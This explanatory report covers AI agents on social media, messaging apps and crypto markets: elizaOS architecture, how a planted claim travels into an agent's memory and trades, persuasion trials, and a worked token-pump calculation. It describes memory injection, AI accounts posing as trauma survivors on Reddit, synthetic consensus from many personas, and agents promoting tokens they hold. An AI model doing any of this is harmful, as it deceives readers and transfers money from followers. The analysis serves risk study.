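# AI agents that act across social media, messaging, trading and games: coordination and influence risks

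## What multi-platform agents are and how they work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting a message or making a payment, and carries them out through software tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the runtime, builds the model's input from incoming messages, reads its output, and then calls a web service, writes to a database or signs a payment accordingly. A multi-platform agent is an agent with accounts on several platforms. It might post on X, answer questions in Discord and Telegram, and trade from its own wallet, with the same character, stored history or money behind every account. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it.

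People use "bot" and "agent" loosely for at least four arrangements. A scripted bot follows rules written by a programmer, such as greeting each new member of a Discord server or selling a holding when its price drops below a set level. Strangers who message it can trigger only what the programmer planned for. A personal assistant uses a language model and may answer in a dozen chat apps, but it answers only its owner. A public persona is a single character, with a name, a manner and a back story, that talks to strangers through an account on each platform. It usually has followers, and sometimes a token they can buy. The fourth arrangement is a group of personas that one operator runs from a single installation. Each can have its own name and posting history, so the group looks to readers like many unconnected accounts.

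The same software can run an assistant, a public persona or a whole set of personas. An operator can turn an assistant into a public persona mostly by changing who is allowed to message it, and can then run twenty personas by loading twenty character descriptions. Outsiders can therefore infer little about an agent's purpose from the framework it runs on.

### The platforms and the markets

X, formerly Twitter, is a public network of short posts, which spread when other users repost or reply to them. Discord is a chat service divided into servers, which are communities with their own channels and moderators. Gamers and cryptocurrency traders use it heavily. Telegram is a messaging app with private chats, large groups and one-way broadcast channels. All three let programs read and write messages through an official interface, subject to each platform's rules.

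A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central administrator. Solana and Ethereum are two large examples. An on-chain action is one that the blockchain records and executes, and a completed transaction is generally irreversible. A wallet is essentially a pair of keys. The public key gives the address that others pay to, and the private key signs outgoing payments, so any person or program with the private key can spend the money. A token is a tradable unit of value that someone issues on a blockchain, often with no backing beyond demand for it. Issuing one takes minutes and costs little.

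The on-chain markets where agents trade consist largely of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone calls them. In the common design, a smart contract called a liquidity pool holds two assets and sets the price between them by a formula. A buyer puts in one asset and takes out the other, which becomes scarcer in the pool and rises in price. In a small pool, even a modest order moves the price noticeably, an effect traders call price impact. Developers use "web3" as a general term for all of this.

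### The runtime in the Eliza paper

The clearest example of how these agents work is Eliza (now elizaOS), an open-source framework for agents with social media accounts and wallets. Gao, Walters and colleagues (January 2025) describe its design in *Eliza*. Several of them built the software, so the paper is good evidence for how the parts fit together but weaker evidence for how well they perform.

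Each agent runs in one runtime. The sample code that creates a runtime takes one character, one model provider, one database and a conversation length (32 messages in the example), plus lists of the parts that the developer wants to attach. Everything else is a replaceable part:

- The character file holds the persona: background, traits, topics and knowledge. It has separate instructions for the style of conversation and the style of social media posts, so the same character can chat at length in Discord and be terse on X. It also names the model and the platforms.
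- Connectors, which the paper calls clients, link the runtime to Discord, X, Telegram and so on.
- Providers are pieces of code that fetch information and put it into the model's input. They can supply the time, a wallet balance, market data or a reading of public sentiment. One of the three built-in providers computes a boredom level from recent messages, which affects how keenly the agent keeps a conversation going.
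- Actions are the things that the agent can do beyond talking. Gao and colleagues list buy and sell orders, reading PDF files, transcribing audio and generating NFTs (unique digital collectibles). Each action has a name and a set of synonyms, so that the system can match "trade tokens" to the action that swaps one token for another.
- Evaluators run over a conversation and extract facts, track goals and build long-term memory.
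- An adapter connects all this to the database that holds the agent's memory.

This design makes it easy to add a channel. A developer with a working Discord agent can add Telegram by attaching another connector, without writing a new persona or new trading code. The trading action is also not tied to any one platform. Gao and colleagues point out that actions can have financial consequences and call validation and error handling essential, but they leave both to whoever writes the action.

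There is little evidence of how well Eliza performs. On GAIA, a test of general question-answering with tools, three Eliza agents voting on each answer scored 19.4% on average, against 29% for GPT-4o and 49.3% for Langfun, the best system in the comparison. The developers compared Eliza with rival web3 frameworks by collecting the opinions of more than 50 researchers and senior blockchain developers, who rated Eliza highest. They list what a trading and posting agent should be able to do but report no measured results for those tasks. The models behind the GAIA scores are also long out of date, so the paper is now useful almost entirely for its architecture.

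### What has changed since the paper

Most of the vocabulary is still in use. Gao and colleagues named three weaknesses of their design: it had no explicit system for routine workflows, it used too much computation when several agents ran at once, and it existed only in TypeScript, a web programming language. The current elizaOS documentation index includes guides to multi-step action planning, recurring background tasks and teams of agents, so the developers have at least worked on the lack of a workflow system.

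The programming languages elizaOS supports appear to have changed during 2026. In February, elizaOS (2026) reported work on a smaller core in Rust, Python and TypeScript, and a month later the project's README listed packages for all three. An August README describes a TypeScript framework again, with no Python or Rust version among its packages, but it comes from another developer's copy of the code, which may not match the main repository in every detail.

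Other changes matter more for an agent with several channels. Connectors are now ordinary plugins, and a plugin can include its own actions, providers and evaluators. The evaluators in the paper process conversations that have already taken place. According to Mintlify's *Architecture Overview*, an unsigned description of the framework from April 2026, some evaluators now run before the runtime stores a message and can block or rewrite it. The overview also lists services for approving actions and for controlling which tools an agent may use.

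Version 2 also makes agents less dependent on conversations. In February, elizaOS (2026) proposed changes including replies that need no room identifier, actions that take arguments directly, and a mode that skips planning and executes a single action. The developers recommend this mode for games. A version had been labelled stable by 20 May 2026, according to NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3*, a mirror of the project's release notes.

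The product's purpose has changed the most. The August README leads with a personal assistant that has calendar, reminders, inbox and health functions, and it offers wallet operations "with approval boundaries". In January 2025, the first design principle was to put web3 developers first.

### One message, from Discord to a trade

Suppose someone in a public Discord channel writes that the makers of FROG, an invented token, will destroy half the supply on Friday. If true, this would probably raise the price. The first five steps below follow elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow*, which appears to describe version 1 of the software. The step to X and the trade draw on other parts of the documentation and on the paper.

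1. The message arrives. The Discord connector passes the text to the runtime with identifiers for the author, the channel and the server. In elizaOS's terms a Discord channel and a Telegram chat both become a "room", and a server or group becomes a "world", so from here on the core treats messages from either platform alike. Code checks whether the agent itself wrote the message and, if so, drops it. The model has seen nothing yet.

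2. The runtime stores it. Code writes the message to the database together with an embedding, a list of numbers computed in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The language model still plays no part. Storage comes before any judgement of the message, so the FROG claim stays in the database even if the agent never answers it.

3. Reply or silence. Code alone settles the simple cases: a direct message always gets an answer, and in a room where the operator has muted the agent, only a message with the agent's name in it does. For an ordinary public channel, a small model sees the character description, the recent messages and the available actions, and returns a one-word verdict. Code reads the word, and either stops or carries on.

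4. The reply. A larger model now sees a fuller prompt, with the personality, information about the people in the room, the time and the recent conversation. It returns a line of reasoning, a list of action names, a list of any further providers and the text of the answer. Code checks that the reasoning and the actions are present and asks again, up to three times, if they are missing. If a newer message has meanwhile come into the same room, code throws the answer away. Otherwise it sends the reply and runs the actions that the model named.

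5. The runtime extracts facts. Once the number of messages exceeds a quarter of the conversation length (more than eight, with a length of 32), a reflection evaluator runs. The model sees the exchange and returns a list of claims. elizaOS's *Complete Developer Guide* gives the format: the claim, its type (fact, opinion or status), whether it already appears in the agent's biography, and whether the agent already knew it. Code saves the result. The format has no field for how likely a claim is or who vouches for it, so one stranger's remark about FROG can enter the database as a fact.

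6. The agent writes on X. Automatic posting is off until the operator turns it on, as elizaOS documents for its X plugin, and by default the code then waits between 90 and 180 minutes from one post to the next. When the time is up, the model sees the character's posting style and whatever the providers have fetched, and drafts a post. In the loop that elizaOS describes, a review against content policies comes next, and then the connector publishes the text.

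7. The agent trades. A user on X replies to ask whether the agent is buying, or a scheduled task starts. The model sees that message, the retrieved claim about FROG, the wallet's holdings and the list of actions, and it picks the swap. In the Solana plugin that Gao and colleagues describe, code then looks up a trust score, which rates both the token and whoever recommended it, and stops if the score is below a minimum. Another piece of code calculates how much to buy at low, medium or high conviction from current market data. From there elizaOS's *DeFi Operations Flow* is entirely mechanical: code requests a quote from Jupiter, a service that finds prices across Solana's markets, works out the amount the agent will receive, checks the price impact, builds the transaction and executes it.

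The sixth step is the weakest link in this chain, because the FROG claim reaches the X post only if something retrieves it. In the examples that elizaOS's *Memory and State* gives, the runtime fetches recent messages by room, and the agent's X timeline is a different room from the Discord channel. Search by meaning works differently. Code turns the query into an embedding *a* and compares it with each stored embedding *b* by cosine similarity:

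similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The sample code keeps at most ten memories that score 0.75 or higher. Developers can limit the search to one room, but this filter is optional. Without it, the search covers everything the agent has stored from every platform, so a query about promising tokens could bring up the Discord message or the fact extracted from it. The agent can also pass information between rooms more directly, using a built-in action that sends a message to a different room. But elizaOS does not document a path from a Discord channel to an X post that is open by default. A developer has to build it, and developers who want a persona that seems to remember things have an obvious reason to do so.

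No step checks whether FROG's makers really plan to destroy half the supply. The code checks who sent the message, whether the answer has the right fields, whether a score clears a threshold, and how far the order would move the price. The trust score comes closest to a check on truth, but it rates the token and the recommender, not the statement. Judging the claim is left to the model, and by the last step the claim may appear in the model's input as one line of background among many, without the conversation it came from.

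### Persona, memory and money

Three things can be common to all of an agent's channels, and the risks specific to multi-platform agents come from them.

One character file supplies the agent's persona to every connector, so a person who has come to like or trust the account in Discord meets the same name and manner on X. The operator can change the persona everywhere at once by editing that file.

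An agent's channels can share memory to different degrees. The Mintlify overview lists three scopes for a stored item: shared, private, or limited to a room. An operator can keep each channel's memory separate, share all of it, or (probably the usual case) keep recent conversations separate while letting the agent search facts extracted from all channels. elizaOS also documents a pattern in which several agents share a pool of memory, each with its own permissions to read, write and delete. An operator with many personas could use this to keep their stories consistent. When memory is shared, memory injection, the planting of false history in an agent's store, can cause problems beyond the channel where it happens.

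A shared wallet links an agent's channels more tightly than anything else, because they all draw on one balance. elizaOS describes a Solana plugin that takes the wallet's private key from the configuration. The code that signs a swap uses that key whether the request came from Telegram, X or a timer. The key doesn't need to appear in the model's input, so keeping it out of the prompt protects it from theft but doesn't prevent a bad trade. To limit exposure, an operator can supply only the public key, which lets the agent view balances but not spend, or require approval before a payment.

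An agent's accounts don't have to share all three of persona, memory and money. For example, twenty different personas can pay from one wallet, and an assistant with no wallet may use the same memory across six apps.

### OpenClaw and Virtuals

OpenClaw is the best-known example of an assistant that its owner can reach through several apps. The owner runs a single process, the Gateway, on their own machine or a rented server. It connects to Discord, Signal, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp, iMessage and other apps at the same time, and sends incoming messages to one agent with tools, scheduled jobs and memory. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a background process that passes every incoming message to a model that can take real actions. According to Agentic AI, a third-party guide, conversations, memory and skills (procedures the agent loads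 when needed) are stored on the machine running the Gateway as plain text files that the owner can read.

OpenClaw's defaults differ from those of elizaOS. All direct messages share the agent's main session, while each group chat gets its own. The owner can therefore start a conversation in WhatsApp and continue it in Telegram. This is convenient if only the owner can send direct messages, but if strangers can too, their messages enter the same session. For users who want to lock the system down, OpenClaw recommends starting with a list of permitted senders and rules on when the agent answers in groups. OpenClaw does not list a wallet among its key capabilities, but developers can add tools through plugins.

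elizaOS began with public characters that trade and OpenClaw with a private helper, but the two projects have since become more alike. The personal assistant in elizaOS's August README would fit OpenClaw's description of itself fairly well. OpenClaw presents the same Gateway as suitable for one laptop or a whole team, with only the configuration changed.

On Virtuals, the creator of an agent typically also issues a token for it, so people can invest in a persona as well as follow it. The platform's developer toolkit, G.A.M.E., divides the work between a planner, which picks the next task toward a goal, and workers, which choose among functions the developer has supplied. An elizaOS agent mostly acts when a message or a timer triggers it, whereas a G.A.M.E. agent can keep going from one self-chosen task to the next. Gao and colleagues, who count Virtuals and G.A.M.E. among their competitors,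 class the platform as closed source and the toolkit as open source. Outsiders can therefore study the toolkit, but they cannot follow a message through the whole platform as they can with elizaOS.

### From late 2024 to 2026

Gao and colleagues date the launch of Eliza to July 2024. Wider interest came that autumn, when Truth Terminal, an X account where a language model posted, became famous alongside a joke token. Early versions of Eliza had connectors for Discord, X and Telegram, and by 1 February 2025 the framework had added connectors for Instagram and for Telegram accounts, according to NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v0.1.9*.

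In November 2025, holders of the elizaOS project's token, ai16z, were exchanging it for a new one named after the project at a ratio of 6:1, according to a digest of the project's Discord (elizaOS, 2025). Agentic AI dates the launch of OpenClaw to late January 2026 and notes that OpenClaw has gone through three names. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened the same month. Version 2 of elizaOS followed in spring 2026. By September 2026, a non-profit foundation was developing OpenClaw.

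Figures on how much these agents are used are poor. The most impressive figure in the Eliza paper, $20 billion, is the combined market value on 1 January 2025 of web3 projects that had built agents on the framework. It reflects what traders thought the projects were worth, including everything they did besides running agents, in a market where prices can fall by half in a month. A claim that there were 50,000 elizaOS agents also circulated in 2025. According to an October digest from elizaOS (2025), when a user asked on the project's Discord where to find the list, someone answering questions there replied that there were not 50,000 and that he did not know why the number had gone out. The digest is machine-generated and does not give his role, but his denial is more believable than the claim because people connected with a project that has a token seldom play down its numbers.

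Agentic AI reports that OpenClaw had 373,000 stars as of May 2026 on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A user can star a project with one click, which shows interest but not that they installed it, let alone gave it public accounts or a wallet. None of these numbers measures how many agents are running, and a good estimate would have to separate private assistants from public personas, and personas from the operators behind them.

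## How a presence on several platforms affects reach and belief

When an agent posts the same claim on several platforms, more people may see it, some people may see it more than once, and some may mistake the agent for several separate sources. An operator can produce any one of these effects without the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

Suppose a persona has 10,000 followers on X, 4,000 members in its Discord server and 3,000 subscribers on Telegram, and that all of them see everything it posts. If nobody belongs to two of these audiences, a claim that goes out in all three places reaches 17,000 people once each. If everyone on Discord and Telegram also follows the persona on X, the claim reaches only 10,000 people, but they see it 1.7 times on average. The number of exposures is the same either way:

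exposures = distinct people reached × average exposures per person

If the audience on each platform stays the same size, more overlap between the audiences means that a persona reaches fewer people, with more repetition. Follower counts don't show this overlap, so they aren't enough to work out the number of distinct people reached (the deduplicated reach). When a persona advertises its Discord server on X, the overlap is probably large, and the extra channels mostly repeat the message to the same people.

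Whether readers mistake one source for several depends mainly on what the accounts look like. If they all have the same name and picture, an attentive reader knows that there is one speaker. An operator who runs twenty personas can deliberately make one source look like many, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic consensus. A single persona can also create this impression by accident, when followers retell its claim in their own words in other chats. Someone who sees the original and two retellings may think the claim has three sources.

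### From a public post to a private conversation

An agent with accounts on several platforms can lead a person from a public post to a group chat and then to a private conversation. In the FROG example, the agent posts the claim about the token's supply on X with a link to its Telegram group. A reader joins and asks whether it is too late to buy. The agent answers in the group and offers to explain the details in a private message.

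At the public stage, the agent can see the person's replies and earlier posts. In the Reddit experiment described in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers used a language model to infer a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The paper does not report how often these guesses were right.

In a group, the agent also sees when members are active, whose opinion they ask for and what they say they own. It doesn't have to take part, since an elizaOS runtime also keeps messages it never answers. In a private conversation, people may mention things they would not say in front of the group, such as how much they have saved or lost, and the conversation can go on for as long as they want.

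The agent can combine these pieces into one profile only if it can tell that the X account, the Telegram account and the private messages come from the same person. The platforms use different identifiers, so the person usually has to supply the link, by using the same name everywhere, mentioning their X account, or giving a wallet address. A wallet address is especially revealing because anyone who has it can look up its balance and past trades on the public ledger.

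### Repetition and apparent independence

People tend to believe a statement more when they have met it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. The marketing researchers Roggeveen and Johar tested two explanations for it. One is that a repeated statement feels familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign of truth. The other is that people assume the repetitions came from different sources, and believe the statement because several sources seem to endorse it. Roggeveen and Johar note that earlier research strongly supports the familiarity explanation.

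If familiarity is the explanation, an agent with an openly identified persona gains from posting four times, largely regardless of whether the posts appear in four places or one. If people instead think they are hearing from several sources, spreading the posts across platforms should help more, because readers can more easily attribute a Discord message and an X post to different speakers than two posts in one feed. Both explanations could be true at once.

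Harkins and Petty found in 1987 that several people who hold an opinion are more persuasive than one only if they seem to have reached it separately. The advantage disappeared when participants learned that the people had all sat on the same committee. Several sources also made participants think harder about a message, but again only if the sources seemed independent or seemed to represent different perspectives. Thinking harder exposes weak arguments as well as strong ones, so it can also work against a persuader.

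Participants in these experiments could discount the committee because someone had told them about it. On social media, nobody tells readers that four accounts share an operator, and the posts may give no hint. The research suggests that disclosure would help, but it can't show how often readers notice the connection on their own.

### Four posts and one source

A small calculation shows how large the mistake can be. A reader gives the FROG claim a 20% chance of being true and then sees it on four channels. Suppose that each post is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This factor of 2 is the post's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

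odds after = odds before × the likelihood ratio of each independent post

A 20% belief means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the posts are independent, the odds after all four are 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, which is a belief of 4/5, or 80%. If one program wrote all four, only the first post counts, because the program copies it to the other channels whether or not the claim is true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the belief should be 33%.

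| Channels on which the reader has seen the claim | Belief if the posts are independent | Belief if one source wrote them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |

Real readers are seldom sure which column they are in. Suppose an account would post the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false (still a ratio of 2), and the reader thinks it equally likely that the accounts are independent and that they are one program. The probability of seeing all four posts is then:

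- if the claim is true: ½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.8 ≈ 0.605
- if the claim is false: ½ × 0.4⁴ + ½ × 0.4 ≈ 0.213

The combined likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so belief should rise to only 42%. Even a 10% suspicion that the accounts share a source lowers the justified level of belief from 80% to 64%. Four independent accounts would all repeat a false claim less than 3% of the time, while a single program running all four would do so 40% of the time. If the claim is false, a common source is therefore a much more likely explanation for four matching posts.

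The ratio of 2 may be too high. An agent that holds FROG gains when others believe the claim. If it would post the claim whether or not it was true, even the first post has a ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 20% however many posts appear. The agent in this example is also only repeating one stranger's remark from a Discord channel, so four honest agents with access to the same stored remark would still count as one source.

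### What the persuasion trials measured

How much a language model can change someone's mind is a separate question from how often the person sees the claim, and researchers have studied it far more thoroughly. The largest trials come from a group around the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. The study had 76,977 participants, according to the preprint. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

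Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. An agent that draws someone from a public post into a private chat therefore moves them to a format that is roughly one and a half times as persuasive, provided that they pay as much attention as a survey participant does.

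Information about the participant helped little. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others with demographic and political details as well. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. So what an agent learns about a person in a group chat may do little to improve its political arguments. It could still help the agent choose whom to approach and when, but these trials did not test that.

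Facts, or claims that looked like facts, mattered more. Telling the models to supply information made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. It also made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.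 They had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved participants, against the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In a further test, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The coached debaters and the AI did equally well only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about 50 words. Under those limits, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

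This result suggests that a multi-platform agent is likely to be most persuasive in private chats, where it has room to make 37 claims. A post on X or a line in a busy Discord channel is too short for that many, so the AI's lead over skilled people probably shrinks there. But even the limited AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and an operator can run many copies of it at once.

Participants could not filter out the errors either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

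In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured behaviour, not just opinion, though giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received is very different from giving away savings.

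Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no remaining effect on donations from either. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A persuader who wants a lasting change may therefore have to talk to people again, and a persona that is present in several apps has more chances to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would preserve or increase the effect.

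### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

All of those participants had agreed to take part in a study. The Zurich researchers wanted to study people who had not, so from November 2024 to March 2025 they ran AI-powered accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

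The system assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. The generic version used only the post. The personalised version also used traits a model had inferred from the author's history. The third version came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post the system drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it went up.

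The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, those in the forum's own style 9%, and human comments 3%. The one-point difference between personalised and generic replies fits the 2025 trials, where personal details also added little. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

The comparison with people is limited because the researchers randomised posts between kinds of AI reply, not between AI and human replies. The 3% is the rate that other commenters achieved. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unwelcome reply, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta also shows only that someone acknowledged a good argument, in a forum people visit for that purpose. The results have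 not been peer reviewed.

Some accounts also claimed false identities. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), written by the forum's moderators, these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may have been persuaded by the supposed experience rather than the argument, and the deltas don't show which.

The moderators' main ethical objections also included the invented identities. Nobody in the forum had consented, its rules banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers had profiled individuals from their posting history. The moderators say the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. They also considered the study unnecessary because OpenAI had done similar research on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The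 Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that people deserve to know when scientists, companies or anyone else has systematically influenced them.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that people who post in the forum ask for counterarguments, that labelling the comments as AI-generated would have made the test impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

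Social importance is an especially weak justification for the invented survivors and counsellors. The researchers could have tested the persuasiveness of AI arguments without having the AI claim a traumatic past, and the results would have been easier to interpret.

According to the researchers, no forum user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. But Reddit told Research Live, for its article *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, since a platform sees technical details about an account that its readers don't.

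### The case for small effects

The trials measured large effects in people who had one conversation and paid attention to it. Both Hackenburg papers describe this as a major limit on how well the results apply to ordinary life. Feeds are crowded, most people don't want to discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes, and the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

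Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people see a post, one in a hundred joins the group chat, and one in ten of those starts a private conversation. If each of those ten conversations shifts opinion by 13 points, the total is 130 points, or 0.013 points per person across the whole audience. If only one in a hundred viewers read the post carefully and shifted by the 7 points of a written message, the total would be 700. The post would then change public opinion more than all the private chats combined. The private chats may matter more for a token with a small liquidity pool, because ten buyers can be enough to move the price.

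The best-known study of a real campaign, by Eady and colleagues (2023), also suggests that effects are small. It examined the Twitter accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. According to a summary by Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and the study detected no effects on opinions or turnout. If other platforms are similar, additional channels may mostly reach the same few heavy users.

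Schroeder and colleagues do not find this reassuring about AI. They argue that the Russian campaign depended on human staff, which limited how much it could post and how fast it could adapt. It also aimed to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a measure of opinions and votes may miss. These are fair points about an operation from 2016. But they also describe the harms from AI-run accounts as conditional, and cheaper, faster posting doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pay attention. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, is similarly cautious in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026). She accepts that AI can deliver more and better propaganda but treats its effect on public opinion as an open question.

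None of these studies randomised the number of platforms. Participants in the Hackenburg trials talked to the persuader in a single chat window, the Zurich accounts posted in one forum, and Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter. A direct test would show one group four posts making the same claim from one account on one platform, a second group the same posts from that account spread across four platforms, and a third group the same posts from four apparently unrelated accounts. Without such a comparison, the added effect of a second or third platform on belief can only be inferred from psychological research on repetition and source independence, because the persuasion trials did not measure it.

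## How posts, prices and wallets affect one another

When purchases by a few persuaded followers are enough to raise a token's price, an agent that owns the token gains and can spend the money on more messages.

### The loop

Suppose the agent in the FROG example already has some FROG in its wallet. It posts about the token, some followers buy, and their purchases raise the price. The agent sells part of its holding at the higher price and spends the money on model calls, servers, advertising or extra accounts. The rise also gives it a reason to post again, because "FROG is up 44% today" may attract people who ignored the first message.

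If an elizaOS agent is instructed to post about recent events, it may well write about its own gains without anyone planning it, because its model can see the wallet balance and market data. These posts can be true, since the price really has gone up. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a paper on AI agents in online culture, suggests that operators could use agents' provocative style to make tokens connected with the agents look valuable, but it leaves the question to further research.

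Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on how much new buying each round of posts produces. Let *r* be the number of dollars that each dollar of buying brings in through the next round. If the first round brings in $20,000 and *r* is below 1, the total is:

20,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 20,000 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the buying adds up to $40,000 and stops, but with *r* at 1 or more, it continues until the agent runs out of people to reach. Every audience is finite, so *r* eventually falls, and the last people to buy are left with tokens that nobody else is waiting to buy.

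### A worked example

How far $20,000 moves the price depends on the liquidity pool. A common type, the constant-product pool, keeps the product of its two balances fixed:

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = *k*

For a very small trade, the price per token is the number of dollars in the pool divided by the number of tokens in it. Suppose there are no trading fees and the FROG pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, so *k* is 100 billion and the price is $0.10. The agent owns another 50,000 tokens.

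Followers now spend $20,000. The pool then has $120,000, so it must hold 100 billion / 120,000 = 833,333 tokens, and the followers have received the other 166,667. They paid an average of $0.12 per token. The price is now 120,000 / 833,333 = $0.144. A 20% increase in the pool's dollars has raised the price by 44%, because the pool also has fewer tokens.

| | Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price |
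|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.100 |
| Followers spend $20,000 | 833,333 | $120,000 | $0.144 |
| The agent sells 50,000 tokens | 883,333 | $113,208 | $0.128 |
| The followers sell everything | 1,050,000 | $95,238 | $0.091 |

The agent sells its tokens for about $6,792. It would have got $4,762 by selling before the posts, so the posts earned it about $2,030 more. When the followers sell, they get back about $17,970 of their $20,000, and their loss of about $2,030 equals the agent's extra gain.

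The amounts match because the pool ends up in the same state as if the agent had sold its tokens and nobody else had traded. In both cases the pool pays out $4,762 in total, so anything the agent receives beyond that comes from the followers.

Followers can also take money from one another. Suppose the agent doesn't sell, and half of the $20,000 arrives before the rest. The early buyers pay 11 cents per token on average and the late buyers 13.2 cents. If the early buyers sell first, they make about $1,800 and the late buyers lose the same amount.

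In a pool a hundred times as large, $20,000 would raise the price by only 0.4% and the posts would earn the agent about $20, so the loop works best with obscure tokens.

A token's market value is its price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so a small purchase can raise it by much more than the amount spent. If there are 10 million FROG, the followers' $20,000 purchase raises the market value from $1 million to $1.44 million. Nobody could take the additional $440,000 out of the pool, because it holds only $120,000.

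Some real agent tokens trade in pools like this. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) describe how a token on Virtuals starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase. Once the token's market value is high enough, it moves to a pool on Uniswap V2, an exchange that uses the constant-product rule.

### Where the loop breaks

A small pool makes the price easy to raise but a large holding hard to sell. If the agent had 500,000 FROG instead of 50,000, the holding would be worth $72,000 at the new price of $0.144, but selling it all would bring in only $45,000 and push the price below $0.06. Real agents commonly face this problem. Every project whose holdings Yu and colleagues examined had at least one token with a market value under $10 million among its main investments. Agents in such shallow markets move prices with their own trades.

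Other traders can also take some of the gain. Anyone can watch a public wallet, and a trader who works out what the agent is about to buy can buy it first and sell at the higher price.

Attention doesn't last, and the agent tokens in the study fell by 93% on average from their highest prices, compared with 54% for SOL, Solana's own currency. The agent tokens peaked close together, mostly in late 2024 and early 2025, which suggests that a general craze for AI tokens mattered more than any one agent's posts. For nearly all of the agents, the value of the treasury (the wallet that holds the project's funds) peaked days or weeks after the token did. The loop would produce this order, but so would a craze that spread from the agents' own tokens to the other tokens in their wallets.

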